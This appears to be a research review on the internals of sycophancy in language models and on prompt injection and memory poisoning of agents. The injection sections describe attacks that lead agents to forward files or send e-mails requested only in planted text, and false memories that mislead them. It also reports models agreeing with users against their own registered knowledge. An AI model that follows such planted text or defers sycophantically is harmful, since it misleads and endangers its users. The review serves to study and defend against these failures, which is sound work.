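Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for override on the basis of twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The experiments use two tasks. In one, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judges a bare statement as true or false. Each task has a version with the right answer and a version with a wrong one. For every attention head, Pandey computes

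importance = length of (average output for wrong answers − average output for right answers)

at the last token of the prompt. Ranking the heads by importance gives one list per task, and the question is how many heads are near the top of both. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads. Of the top 15 on each list, 13 were the same, when chance would give about one. Across the twelve models, the two lists shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. When Pandey replaced the true/false task with one that didn't involve judging correctness, the overlap in Gemma fell to 5 of 15.

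Pandey then set the output of Gemma's 13 shared heads to zero. The model went from agreeing with 28% of users' wrong answers to agreeing with 81%, while its accuracy on true/false statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. These heads therefore help the intact model resist a mistaken user, but it doesn't need them to judge a statement on its own. They may pass on a judgement that is also represented elsewhere in the network.

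The overlap between the lists is less surprising than it looks, because the user states an opinion in both versions of the first task and only its correctness changes. The method therefore finds heads that respond to whether an answer is right, and can't find heads that respond to the user having an opinion. The overlap does show that a wrong answer affects much the same heads whether or not a user endorses it.

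The heads' effect also varies by model. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing them lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing their outputs with averages raised agreement by only 3.5 points, which is indistinguishable from noise. Pandey suggests that larger models have redundant pathways. Removing a residual-stream direction computed from the difference between wrong and right opinions had a clearer effect, raising agreement by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B.

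Training can reduce sycophancy while leaving the shared heads in place. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer training on top, and it agreed with wrong answers 3.5% of the time, compared with 39% for the older model. The two tasks still shared 51 of their top 72 heads, compared with 57 in the older model. Pandey also trained Mistral-7B to disagree with mistaken users, which cut agreement from 28% to 2%. A probe fitted on users' opinions still picked out false statements almost as well as before (AUROC 0.836, down from 0.844).

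Pandey concludes that training masks the mechanism and doesn't remove it. In support of this, removing the direction raised agreement by 27 points in the newer Llama, more than in the older one. But the newer model's agreement still rose only to about 30%, below the older model's rate with the direction intact, so much of the newer model's improvement doesn't depend on this direction.

### The trials where the model gave in

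Showing that a model registers an error and agrees anyway requires finding the error signal in the runs where it agreed. Pandey's main experiments don't separate out those runs. The heads, directions and probes all come from comparing wrong opinions with right ones, regardless of how the model replied. Gemma-2-2B resisted 72% of the wrong opinions, so its averages come mostly from runs where it resisted.

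The ablation has the same limitation. The rise from 28% to 81% comes from cases in which the intact model would not have been sycophantic. In the 28% of cases where the intact model was sycophantic, the signal may have been present but outweighed, or it may have been too weak from the start.

One analysis does separate the runs. Pandey used the logit lens to measure how strongly each layer favoured the right reply over its opposite, and computed

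gap = average preference when the model resisted − average preference when it gave in

In Gemma-2-2B, the gap peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 of 26 and ended at 8.9, so the peak was 127% above the final value. In Mistral-7B, the peak was 89% above the final value but came only at layer 30 of 32. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was largest at the final layer. Pandey interprets the peak in the smaller models as a sign that they select the right reply and later override it.

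The gap can't establish that, because it only measures the difference between the two kinds of run. If the preference at the peak is 25 when the model resists and 5 when it gives in, the gap is 20, and the model favoured the right reply in both cases. If the values are 12 and −8, the gap is also 20, but the model was already leaning towards agreement when it gave in. If anything, a large gap in the middle layers suggests that the two kinds of run already differed there.

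Qwen3-8B provides a better hint. It agreed with every wrong opinion in the test set, so it probably also agreed with nearly all of the wrong opinions used to fit its probe. The probe could still tell false statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.85, so something like an error signal was probably present while the model agreed. But the model may not have been deferring. It scored 50% on the true/false statements, which is what a model would score by always giving the same answer. It may have been inclined to say yes to everything, like the very small Qwen model that answered "YES" to every logic problem.

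A direct test would label each run by the model's actual reply. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes suitable data, in which a professor asserts something and asks what the model believes. A reply counts as sycophantic only if it agrees with a false claim. Of the other replies, 29% agree with a true claim, so a probe that merely detects agreement will get those wrong. The test should also exclude lucky guesses, as *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) does by keeping only questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the answer options are swapped. If the error signal is then stronger when the model agrees with a false claim than with a true one, the model has registered the error.

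The nearest existing evidence comes from models that reason in writing. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four of them, with up to 8 billion parameters, on science questions that each model usually answered correctly when asked alone. A user first talks about their worries or experiences and then suggests a wrong answer. In one example, a tsunami has destroyed the village of the user's grandmother. Asked what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates, the user suggests tidal waves and sedimentation instead of earthquakes and volcanoes. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, Duszenko measured

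log (probability of the right answer / probability of the user's answer)

This was 5.4, or about 220 to 1 in favour of the right answer if the logarithm is natural. In the fifth sentence, the model mentioned the village and leaned towards tidal waves, and the measure dropped to −2.4, or about 11 to 1 against the right answer.

To find such turning points systematically, Duszenko let the model complete its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor if it lowers the share of right answers by at least 50 percentage points. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 87% of the runs that ended in agreement contained one. In those runs, the model must still have been reaching the right answer at least half the time just before the anchor, so the user's message alone hadn't made the answer inaccessible.

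The models then seem to be revising their judgement more than agreeing with the user against it. The most common type of anchor, at 41%, was a plausible but wrong argument for the user's answer. The models' own reasoning seems to lead them to the error, usually early on, so the result may not apply to models that answer without reasoning first.

### Patching and steering

Wang and colleagues patched late activations from runs without a user's opinion into runs with one, and agreement with the opinion fell by 36% in Llama 3.1 8B. The reverse swap raised it to 47%. They patched layer 32 of Llama, its last, and layer 27 of Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28. Activations that late already reflect the coming answer, so the experiment can't show whether the opinion overrode the model's knowledge or blocked its retrieval.

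Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, intervened earlier in the model's computation. They fitted probes to detect whether a model keeps or abandons a right answer when the user replies with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They then steered the model by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to its activations. Steering at selected attention heads reduced the share of right answers that Llama 3.2 3B abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0%. Steering along a random direction also lowered it, to 42.7%, so part of the effect isn't specific to sycophancy. In Gemma 3 4B the share fell only from 40.7% to 34.4%. Steering the MLPs or the residual stream worked less well in both models.

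They also tried a truthful direction from earlier research, which separates right answers from wrong ones. Steering Gemma along it produced more right answers both before and after the challenge, but the model abandoned them about as often as it did without steering. The two directions shared only about a third of their top heads.

This seems to contradict the heavy overlap that Pandey found. Pandey attributes the low overlap in the earlier work to differences in how the prompts were written. Another possible reason is that the user in these dialogues never proposes an answer. A signal that marks "Sydney" as wrong has little to respond to when the user only asks whether the model is sure. Strengthening the signal might therefore help when the user makes a false claim but not when the user only expresses doubt.

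Genadi and colleagues found that the attention heads most predictive of sycophancy attend mostly to the user's disagreement and the model's own apology. This fits their account of why steering works, but attention patterns don't always show which heads affect the output. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes a head whose attention shifted more than any other's when the prompt contained a persona designed to elicit sycophancy, yet removing that head barely changed the model's output.

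Agreement about opinions is a useful comparison because the model has no stored fact to override. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines replies in which a model gives up either a factual correction or a neutral stance after a user pushes back. In Gemma 3 12B, a probe fitted on the factual cases had an AUROC of 0.98 on new factual cases and 0.91 on opinions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding scores were 0.91 and 0.61.

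In Gemma, then, giving in about a fact looks much like giving in about an opinion, which suggests a general tendency to yield. In Llama, the two look like different processes. The researchers read the activations at the end of the reply, so the probes may partly detect the reply's content. But steering also suggested that the processes differ in Llama. A single direction for both kinds lowered Llama's sycophancy to at best 11% on facts and 14% on opinions before its replies degraded too much, while two separate directions lowered it to 9% and 7%.

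### The user as one source among many

Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy is a failure of in-context updating, the general process by which a model revises its answers when it reads something new. They varied who made a false claim, and they also varied the source's stated reliability, telling the models that it was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the source's wrong answer more often when the stated reliability was higher.

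In another test, the user and a more credible source, such as a professor, endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt. When the models changed their answer, they chose the credible source's answer more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. If these changes mainly reflected a tendency to please the user, the models should have chosen the user's answer more often.

Arguments also persuade models more than bare assertions do. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of suggesting a wrong solution. Adding a plausible justification reduced performance by 34% relative to normal, compared with 11% and 7% for the other two. But the justifications were real mistakes by other models, so they may have been errors that language models are especially prone to.

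The models' sycophancy changed little with who would see the reply. To check that the models weren't ignoring this information, Shapira and colleagues added a side task in which one option earned points only if the user received the reply, and the models used the information there. Sycophancy could still have begun as a way to please users, because training on human approval may have made agreement a habit that persists even when the user won't see the reply.

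Models also still give some extra weight to the user's own opinion. Wang and colleagues found 13.6% more agreement on average when the prompt stated an expert's opinion in the first person ("I believe") than in the third ("they believe").

If sycophancy is part of in-context updating, models that resist users should also be harder to correct. To test this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that a model had first answered wrongly and suggested the right answer. In the other half of the set, the model had first answered correctly and the suggestion was wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions from users and 27% of those from credible sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%.

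A model that accepted every right suggestion and no wrong ones would score 50%. At 27%, Opus 5 must have rejected at least 23 of every 50 right answers that credible sources offered it. Sonnet 5, at 98%, must have accepted at least 48 of every 50 wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer from a textbook isn't necessarily a failure, because the model can judge only by the evidence it has. But Opus 5 looks robust on a test of sycophancy partly because it rarely changes its answer, whatever the source.

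### Removing a thousand weights

Correlated behaviour could still have separate causes, so Shapira and colleagues looked for weights that sycophancy depends on and removed them. They started with 512 replies in which a model had given in to a user. For each weight *w*, they estimated how setting it to zero would change the loss, a number that is higher when the model finds a reply less likely:

change in loss ≈ −*w* × (slope of the loss with respect to *w*)

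For example, a weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.2 has an estimated effect of +0.1, so removing it should make the sycophantic reply less likely. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the rest to zero, about one in ten million of those they could have removed. None of the examples used to choose these weights involved a source other than the user.

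In Llama 3.1 8B, pruning reduced the share of answers that changed under a user's influence from 57.4% to 37.5%. Performance on general benchmarks changed little, and removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect on sycophancy. But the pruned models also responded less to credible sources, including when those sources were right. The table shows, in log-odds, how far each claim moved the model in the direction the claim favoured.

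| Claim in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen2.5 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source suggests a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source suggests the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Reliable source doubts a wrong answer | 1.84 | 1.57 | 17.20 | 11.29 |

In Llama, pruning reduced the influence of a user's mistake by 35% and that of a valid correction by 53%, so it reduced useful updating more than sycophancy. In Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 25%.

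The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. This selected 30% of the original weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama. Repeating the original selection with new examples of sycophancy recovered 70% and 85%, while selecting for plain factual recall recovered about 1%. Sycophancy and updating from reliable sources therefore rely on partly overlapping sets of weights.

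The shared weights might do something simpler than weigh evidence, such as copy a suggested option from the prompt into the answer. Removing them would then weaken the effect of a user's claim and a textbook's alike. The last row of the table helps test this, because a source that only expresses doubt gives the model no option to copy. In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of doubt by only 15%, so copying could account for much of the loss. In Qwen, it reduced the effect by 34%, more than for a right suggestion, so copying can't be the whole explanation.

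### Registering an error and still giving way

Override and updating are easier to reconcile than the two papers suggest. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, has a place for both:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose a model's parametric knowledge favours Canberra over Sydney as Australia's capital by 9 to 1. The user says Sydney, and the model treats this statement as 20 times more likely if the capital is Sydney than if it is Canberra, which shifts the odds to 20 to 9 in favour of Sydney. The model has detected that the claim conflicts with its parametric knowledge, and it has also revised its answer. The error is the factor of 20, which is far too high for an unsupported opinion. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule only as a standard for judging updates and don't assume that models compute this way.

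In this picture, Pandey's heads could help supply the old odds, and the weights that Shapira and colleagues removed could help supply the strength of the evidence. If so, removing the heads should make a model more sycophantic, and removing the weights should make it less so. Both effects occurred, with Qwen3-8B as the main exception.

The explanations do make different predictions about the model's state once it has agreed. If it is agreeing against its own assessment, a truth probe should still score "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as false. If it has revised its answer, the score should rise, and it should rise more when the claim comes from a textbook than from the user. The probe results so far are mixed. Qwen2.5-7B's correctness score dropped when a user talked it out of a right answer, which suggests revision, but in Llama 3.3 70B a probe could still distinguish sycophantic answers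 from honest ones.

Another useful experiment would be to zero the attention heads Pandey identified and then show the model a textbook with a false claim. If the heads signal a conflict with stored knowledge, zeroing them should make the model more likely to agree with the textbook as well as with users. If the model only becomes more likely to agree with users, the heads have more to do with deference.

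### Remedies and what they cost

Strengthening the error signal would work only if the signal is present when the model gives in, which is still uncertain. Developers would also have to check the effect in each model, because removing the same kind of heads had opposite effects in Gemma and Qwen. A deeper problem is that the signal can only mark what conflicts with the model's beliefs. If a model wrongly believes that Australia's capital is Sydney and a user corrects it, a stronger signal would make it reject the correction.

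Training can instead directly reduce the influence of the user's claim. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) takes a question, adds a user's preference for a wrong answer, and trains the model to respond as it did to the question alone. This doesn't require knowing whether the model overrides its belief or updates it. But it could teach a model to ignore all suggestions, including valid corrections. The evaluation wouldn't reveal this, because it measured only how often the model picked the user's suggested answer and how accurate it was on questions without suggestions.

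Adding examples in which the user is right only partly solves this. When Pandey trained Mistral and Gemma, the user was right in half of the training examples, so the models couldn't succeed by always disagreeing. But a model that already knows the answer can handle both kinds of example without learning anything from the user. To learn to update its answers, it also needs questions that it gets wrong at first, paired with good evidence for the right answer.

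Instructions can reduce sycophancy but harm a model's other abilities. When Shapira and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to consider whether a user's claim is correct before agreeing, the share of answers it changed fell from 57.4% to 21.8%, a bigger improvement than pruning achieved. But its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell from 57.0% to 35.9%. The same instruction barely helped Qwen. Across the prompts and steering methods they tried, methods that reduced deference to users more also tended to reduce updating from credible sources more (correlations of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones).

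*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found the same trade-off with several other interventions, sometimes even when the researchers optimised for both goals together. The directions for yielding to pressure and for updating on evidence partly overlap, so steering against one also suppresses the other. Making the steering direction perpendicular to the direction to be preserved reduced this damage, but the gains were modest and varied between models.

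Developers therefore need to measure both kinds of change. Suppose a model abandons 50% of its right answers under unsupported pressure and corrects 80% of its wrong ones when given good evidence. One remedy changes these figures to 20% and 75%, and another to 10% and 30%. The second remedy would score better on a test that measures only sycophancy, even though the model would then reject most valid corrections.

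## False facts and planted instructions in what a model reads

A user who names Sydney as Australia's capital is usually mistaken, but someone can also plant text in a web page, e-mail or document to make a model that reads it serve them instead of its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The planted text may contain an instruction, such as a request to forward the user's files, or it may only state something false. A model needs to know what its user asked for and where the other text came from to resist a planted instruction, and its context normally contains both. It can resist a false fact only if it knows the true one or has a reason to distrust the source.

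Detectors catch planted instructions much more reliably than false facts. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built a detector that checks documents for commands, odd formatting and contradictions before a model answers from them. It caught every planted instruction, but only 53% of the documents with an added contradicting statement, 20% of those with misleading qualifiers, and none of those in which the researchers had only swapped a name or number. Each test had about 15 altered documents, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between catching all and catching none is too large to be noise.

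### Noticing an instruction and following it anyway

Models seem to register planted instructions internally. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied eight open models as tool-calling agents in AgentDojo, a test suite that simulates banking, travel booking, office work and Slack. Just before each of the agent's turns, a linear probe on its activations predicted whether the latest tool result contained a planted instruction. The probe's AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98 on tasks and attacks unlike those used to fit it.

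A strong probe signal didn't keep a model from carrying out attacks. The probe scored 0.976 in Qwen3-8B, which carried out 24.1% of the attacks it encountered, and 0.948 in GLM-5.2, which carried out 0.4%.

To find out what went wrong in Qwen3-8B, the researchers took 634 turns at which the model had just read a planted instruction and the probe had flagged it. They used GPT-5.4 to compare the model's written reasoning with its next action. In 47.0% of the turns, the model named the risk in its reasoning but didn't act defensively. In 30.9% it never mentioned the risk, and in 22.1% it named the risk and acted safely. The model therefore acted safely in only about a third of the turns where it had named the risk.

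These turns came from settings where Qwen3-8B was especially vulnerable, so the rates would probably be lower elsewhere. Dong and colleagues also report how well a defensive response predicted that the attack would fail, and their figures imply that more than a quarter of the turns without one still came from runs where the attack failed.

The pattern resembles override because the model acts against a fact it has registered, but here that fact is about its prompt rather than one retrieved from its weights.

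Dong and colleagues tried to close the gap by making the model reason about the danger. Whenever the probe fired, they started the model's reasoning with a few sentences saying that it had just seen untrusted content and must not carry out tasks from it. On a set of difficult attacks, this lowered the success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% in Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero in Qwen3.5-27B. Inserting the same sentences at every turn, without the probe, worked about as well against attacks (3.6% in Qwen3-8B). But Qwen3-8B then completed only 54.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 69.1% when the sentences were inserted only after the probe fired. The protection therefore comes from the added reasoning, and the probe mainly limits how much that reasoning interferes with ordinary tasks.

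Some failures remained after this intervention. In one, the model correctly worked out which restaurant to recommend, then sent an e-mail requested only in the planted text.

An alternative is to change the internal signal directly, but a signal that can be read doesn't always affect behaviour. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave models the same command either as something to carry out or as part of a note to summarise. A probe could tell the two apart in Qwen2.5-7B (AUROC 0.924), even when the link between quotation marks and role was the reverse of that in the data used to fit the probe. They then replaced the component of the activations along the probe's direction with its value from a prompt that called for a different tool. This never changed the model's choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but changed it in 82% to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22. Both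 prompts contained genuine user requests and differed only in the tool they called for, so the direction seems to carry information about the choice of tool as well as about whether a text is an instruction.

### Signals that depend on whether the attack works

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five internal signals on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. They gave each model 2,000 prompts with planted instructions and 1,000 harmless ones, and checked whether the reply followed the planted instruction. The attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma. For each signal, they measured how well it separated successful and failed attacks from the same harmless prompts:

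| Signal (AUROC) | Qwen, attack succeeded | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack succeeded | Gemma, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Probe by Dong and colleagues | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

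PIShield is a linear classifier trained to tell prompts with planted instructions from clean ones, and the version with the Jacobian lens looks for words related to attacks. Both detect planted instructions better when the attack fails. Attention Tracker measures how far certain attention heads shift away from the user's instruction, and the role-confusion score measures how closely the model's internal representation of the planted text resembles that of a trusted system message. These two and the probe by Dong and colleagues detect planted instructions better when the attack succeeds.

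Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant attack is easy to recognise and therefore to refuse, while a subtle one produces a weaker sign of recognition and influences the reply more. Attention behaves differently because a model can't follow a planted instruction without drawing on the planted text. On Qwen, PIShield and Attention Tracker have almost the same overall AUROC (0.793 and 0.794), even though PIShield is much worse at catching the attacks that work. Pandey's error signal for sycophancy has a similar weakness, since it came largely from runs in which the model had resisted the user.

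The comparison can't show that recognition causes the refusal, because the successful and failed attacks are different texts. Gupta and Tembey had also strengthened some of the successful ones by adding a line that presented the planted instruction as authoritative. A better test would change a single attack slightly until its outcome flips, then compare the activations. Independent evidence does support separating an attack's presence from its influence. Gupta and Tembey describe BASIS, a system with one probe for whether a prompt contains an attack and another for whether the attack will succeed. The first probe detected attacks perfectly, but its score predicted their success with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the probe trained on outcomes.

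### What the probes learn besides the attack

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, show that probes of this kind partly learn features of the conversation rather than the injection itself. The usual test takes its harmless examples from other moments of the same attacked runs, so they differ from the attacks in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. A classifier given only seven numbers describing position and length, with no access to the model, reached an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98. As with Jayabahu's ally probe, a high score therefore doesn't establish which label the probe has learned, since position and length could also explain it.

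The researchers then compared each attack with the same moment in a run without planted text. Probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of these clean moments across six models. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like the attack and 90% of harmless instructions meant for people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

Adding clean moments and harmless notices to the training data reduced these false alarms to 17%, 11% and 33%. The probe still detected a real signal after this correction, and its AUROC for distinguishing attacks from matching clean moments rose from 0.87 to 0.98. With a stricter threshold set on normal traffic, the new probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, up from 79% for the old one, although most of this gain came from a better classifier rather than the new data.

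The new probe is less reliable in applications it wasn't trained on. There it caught 82% of successful attacks, about the same as the old probe, and at its default threshold it flagged only 58% of attacks without special formatting. The tests in familiar applications may also overstate its reliability, because AgentDojo reuses the same attacker accounts.

Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple classifier that saw only the words of the latest tool result. It separated attacks from clean moments at least as well as the probe did, though its threshold worked poorly on new applications. A high probe score is weak evidence that a model understands it is under attack, because much of the information is available from the words alone. The 47.0% figure from Dong and colleagues doesn't have this weakness, because the model followed a planted instruction in all 634 turns and the evidence of recognition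 came from its written reasoning. Kale and Vishwanath didn't test attacks designed to evade the probe.

### A false statement contains no instruction

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested the effect of false facts planted in an agent's memory, a store of past conversations that the agent searches when it answers. For each of 120 questions about a user, the attack added three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in ordinary language. The planted exchanges made up 1.2% of the memory, but accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

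The memory system screened each new entry before storing it, but rejected none of the 360 false memories. On a separate test, the same screening caught 83% of planted instructions. Much of that 83% came from a stage that looks for passwords and other secrets, so the figure overstates how well the screening recognises instructions themselves. Even a better instruction detector would not have caught the false memories, because they contained no instructions.

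In one example, the user has 20 Spotify playlists, but a planted exchange gives the number as 15. Nothing in the wording marks 15 as false. In the Canberra example, a model can compare the user's claim with its parametric knowledge, but no model learned in training how many playlists this person has. Override, blocked retrieval, erasure and relabelling all require that the model could have given the right answer unaided. It couldn't have done so here, so a truth probe, a lens or a fresh conversation can't recover the number 20 from the weights.

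The true number may still be elsewhere in the context. In a version of the experiment with no defence at retrieval, the search returned genuine evidence for 99% of the questions, alongside the planted entries. An agent could therefore notice that its memories conflict, but to choose between 20 and 15 it would need to know which record to trust.

Karunanidhi's system tried to supply this by labelling each memory with the channel it came from. It ranked memories by a weighted sum that included similarity to the question and trust in the channel. A trusted memory stays ahead of an untrusted one only if the untrusted one's lead in similarity is smaller than

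trust weight × difference in trust / similarity weight

With the original weights, the limit was 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The planted memories repeated the question's wording and led by 0.32, so the labels had almost no effect and accuracy was 32%. A higher trust weight raised the limit to 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 = 0.544, and accuracy recovered to 48%.

With the higher weight, accuracy fell from 86% to 4% when nobody had planted anything and the genuine answers came through an untrusted channel, because the ranking excluded every genuine answer. A channel label records where a statement came from, and untrusted channels often carry true statements. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved text that untrusted sources can fill, but hasn't tested this.

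### Training a model to be suspicious

If a model can't recognise a false fact, developers might train it to be more careful about acting on what it reads. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how well a model's stated distrust predicts its behaviour. The researchers wrote 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and schedules. Five models rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7, and then a user asked them to do what the notice called for. The models carried out the harmful action for 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated 3 or lower.

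This gap between judgement and action exists partly because the model obeys the user. When the user only forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, but useful actions on genuine notices fell by about as much. The model's knowledge also matters. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every false request for payments or passwords, but it acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules and other logistics, which it had no way to check.

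The researchers then trained two models on 249 false notices, for which the right response was to refuse, and 249 genuine ones. A control version of each model trained only on genuine notices. The test used 204 real attacks from fact-checking archives and scam text messages, along with 203 genuine requests:

| Model and test | Harmful actions: untrained | Harmful: control | Harmful: trained | Genuine requests completed: control | Genuine: trained |
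|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rates credibility first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, rates credibility first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

The control training made both models more compliant, so the untrained models are the fairer comparison for judging the benefit. Training helped a great deal when the model had to rate the notice first, but Gemma then failed to complete about one genuine request in six. Without the rating, these failures almost disappeared, but the models also lost much of the protection, and Llama's improvement varied a lot between training runs.

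A simple warning about misinformation can interfere even more with genuine requests. It reduced Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also reduced its completion of genuine requests from 89% to 48%. Neither remedy gives the model the missing facts, so it has to rely on signs that a notice is suspicious, and some genuine notices have the same signs.

### Which defences need the model's own knowledge

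Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, sort false claims by what could refute them: evidence the agent can inspect, the model's own knowledge, or something outside its view. When they gave security agents misleading documents, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted, but both accepted others. Better parametric knowledge should help with false claims like the one about Sydney, but it can't help with the playlists. Applied to the defences in this section, the distinction gives the following picture, which is partly inference:

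| Defence | What it needs | False capital | False playlist count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare answers with and without the passage | The model's own knowledge | Reveals a conflict | No earlier answer to compare |
| Read a conflict signal from the activations | The model's own knowledge | May reveal a conflict | No stored fact to conflict with |
| Weigh sources | Reliable records of origin | Helps if the false source has the lower label | Helps if the true record has the higher label |
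| Consult an outside record | Access to that record | Can correct the answer | Can correct the answer |

Comparing a model's answers with and without a passage requires a separate request that leaves the passage out. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) distinguishes a model's prior answer from its answer given the passage, but in its test the model gives the prior answer while the passage is still visible, so the passage may have influenced it. Even a separate request only shows whether the two answers disagree. A system that always keeps the prior answer will reject valid corrections, as the fresh-conversation policy of Dutta and colleagues did.

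An internal conflict signal has the same limitation and is also less certain. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe at layer 13 of Llama 3 8B detected conflicts between context and stored knowledge with about 80% accuracy. If the probe is right 80% of the time whether or not there is a conflict, and one passage in 100 conflicts with the model's stored knowledge, only about 4% of its warnings would be correct. Some of the real conflicts would also come from outdated knowledge in the model.

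The model could instead tell the user about the conflict and let them decide. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) therefore scores whether a model mentions a conflict, in its answer or its reasoning, separately from which side it takes.

Defences against planted instructions can often work without relying on what the model knows. Some systems restrict what retrieved text can make an agent do, whether or not the model recognises an attack. Others check the agent's actions. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small separate model to find hijacked steps from a log of tool calls and the user's contact list. It flagged none of 218 runs in which the agent had resisted an attack, and its F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.983. However, the logs were synthetic, and checking completed runs can't stop actions the agent has already taken.

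These checks offer little protection against a false fact that affects only what the model tells the user. An agent that wrongly tells its user they have 15 playlists hasn't contacted a stranger or taken an unauthorised action, so nothing in the log looks wrong. To catch the error, a check would have to look up the number in the user's Spotify account.
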